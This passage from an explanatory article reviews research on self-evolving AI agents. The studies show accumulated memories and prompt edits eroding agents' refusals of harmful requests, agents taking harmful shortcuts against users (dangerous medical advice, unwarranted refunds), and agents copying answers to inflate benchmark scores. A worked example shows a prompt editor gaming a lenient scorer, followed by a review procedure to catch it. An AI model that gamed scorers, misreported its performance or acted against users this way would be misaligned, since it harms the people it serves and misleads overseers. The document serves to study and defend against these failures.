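Changing a model's prompt instead of its weights does not protect against a flawed scorer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares reward hacking through weights, selection among answers, and prompts. It shows that the three methods can't be ranked by risk based only on how far each moves a model from its original behaviour.

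### Memories that weaken safe behaviour

Lessons can also do damage that the task score doesn't measure. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. They had a coding agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through a set of real software problems three times and write down strategies. They then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in the prompt:

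| | Without strategies | With strategies | With a warning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Produced the harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The warning told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. It recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals. In the remaining cases, the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

A second experiment tested whether memories of past success could lead agents to act against the interests of users or the business. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings. In one case, a medical agent with a record of successful reassurance advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases with the memories and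 in none without them. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the experiment does not measure how often agents build up such memories.

They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which Qwen2.5-72B built up its own memory. Its behaviour was stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with high ratings. This one misleading success seems to have been enough to cause the collapse, though the timing is approximate because each check used only ten test requests.

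In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked whether longer prompts could explain this kind of damage. Their agents learned only from harmless tasks. The table shows the percentage of harmful web requests each agent then carried out. For the last column, they replaced the lessons with extra detail in the system instructions, keeping the prompt the same length.

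| Model | No lessons | Lessons from harmless tasks | Same length, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The lessons' content clearly matters here, unlike in the tampering experiments. A likely reason is that the lessons are about getting tasks done and rarely about when to stop. On household tasks, however, 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe responses occurred simply because the lessons had fixed formatting problems that had stopped the agent from completing the request. Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

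*MemEvoBench* (2026) found that misleading memories caused unsafe behaviour in tests of nine models, and that biased user feedback made the behaviour worse over time. Safety instructions in the prompt gave limited protection, and correcting the memory worked better.

A list of algebra tips is unlikely to have these effects, but the risk is greater for agents that can run code, spend money or advise people. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that evidence of capability isn't evidence of safety. The regression tests for such an agent should therefore include harmful requests it must refuse and similar but harmless ones it must complete.

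### A review procedure

Suppose a scorer marks an answer as correct if the right value appears anywhere on the answer line. For √(x + 7) = x − 5, the solver finds 2 and 9 and answers 2. The critic replies that 9 was missing from the answer line, and the editor writes this instruction:

*Write every candidate solution on the answer line, because the scorer accepts any line that contains the correct value.*

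On 200 selection questions, the old prompt gets 150 right. The new one fixes 16 wrong answers and breaks 2 right ones, so the score rises from 75% to 82% (p ≈ 0.001) and the instruction passes the paired test. But on 40 questions the solver now lists several values where it used to choose one, and that choice had been wrong on 16 of them and right on 24. If only a single correct final answer counts, 124 answers are right, and accuracy has fallen from 75% to 62%.

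A review in five steps would stop this instruction:

| Step | In the example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Record the question, the failed answer and the critique behind each instruction | The record shows that the solver never checked 2 in the original equation, so the rule about extra solutions is the right fix | Engineering practice |
| Keep safety and format rules outside the editable text | A fixed rule allows only the final answer on the answer line, and the new instruction contradicts it | Some evidence for format rules, engineering practice for safety rules |
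| Reject instructions that refer to the scorer | The reviewer rejects the instruction for its second half alone | Evidence from Biddulph and Carroll's deletions |
| Retest old instructions when the model changes | A newer solver may check its roots unprompted, so the replacement rule may no longer be needed | Evidence that lessons often transfer poorly between models |
| Keep a rollback copy | If the instruction gets through, the builder restores the last good version | Engineering practice, with a little evidence on what to copy |

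The first step is useful because instructions with identical wording can have different origins. Wahi gives the example of a limit on contract length, which will hold for new contracts if it comes from a professional standard but may not if the optimiser inferred it from three failed cases. No experiment has measured how much these records help, but keeping them takes almost no effort.

Rejecting instructions that mention the scorer won't catch a reworded version such as *Write every candidate solution on the answer line so that none is lost*. Reading a few of the 16 repaired answers would reveal the trick, and so would a question with a deliberately wrong answer key, which Wahi calls a canary. If the key for √(x + 7) = x − 5 were 2, a solver that checks its roots would fail, while one that lists every candidate would pass. In Wahi's system, an unanswerable question helped expose agents that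 were copying answers from saved files and had scored 100% on a set where their true score was 68.1%.

To retest old instructions on a new model, a builder can run the model without each one in turn and delete those that no longer help. Melcer and colleagues warn that their findings may need rechecking on future models, since some already contradict results from older models.

Rollback is needed even after careful review. Wahi's automatic checks logged 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds of editing. In six of these, a reviewing model had approved an edit that then lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

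The copy should include the agent's memory as well as its prompt. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) changed an agent's description of itself from cautious to decisive, let it collect memories, and then restored the original description. A judge model's rating of the decisive style rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the change and fell only to 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the increase remained. The test covered one model family and five tasks, so that fraction is only a rough guide. A builder who restores an old prompt should also remove or recheck the memories that the agent stored while the bad instruction was in use.
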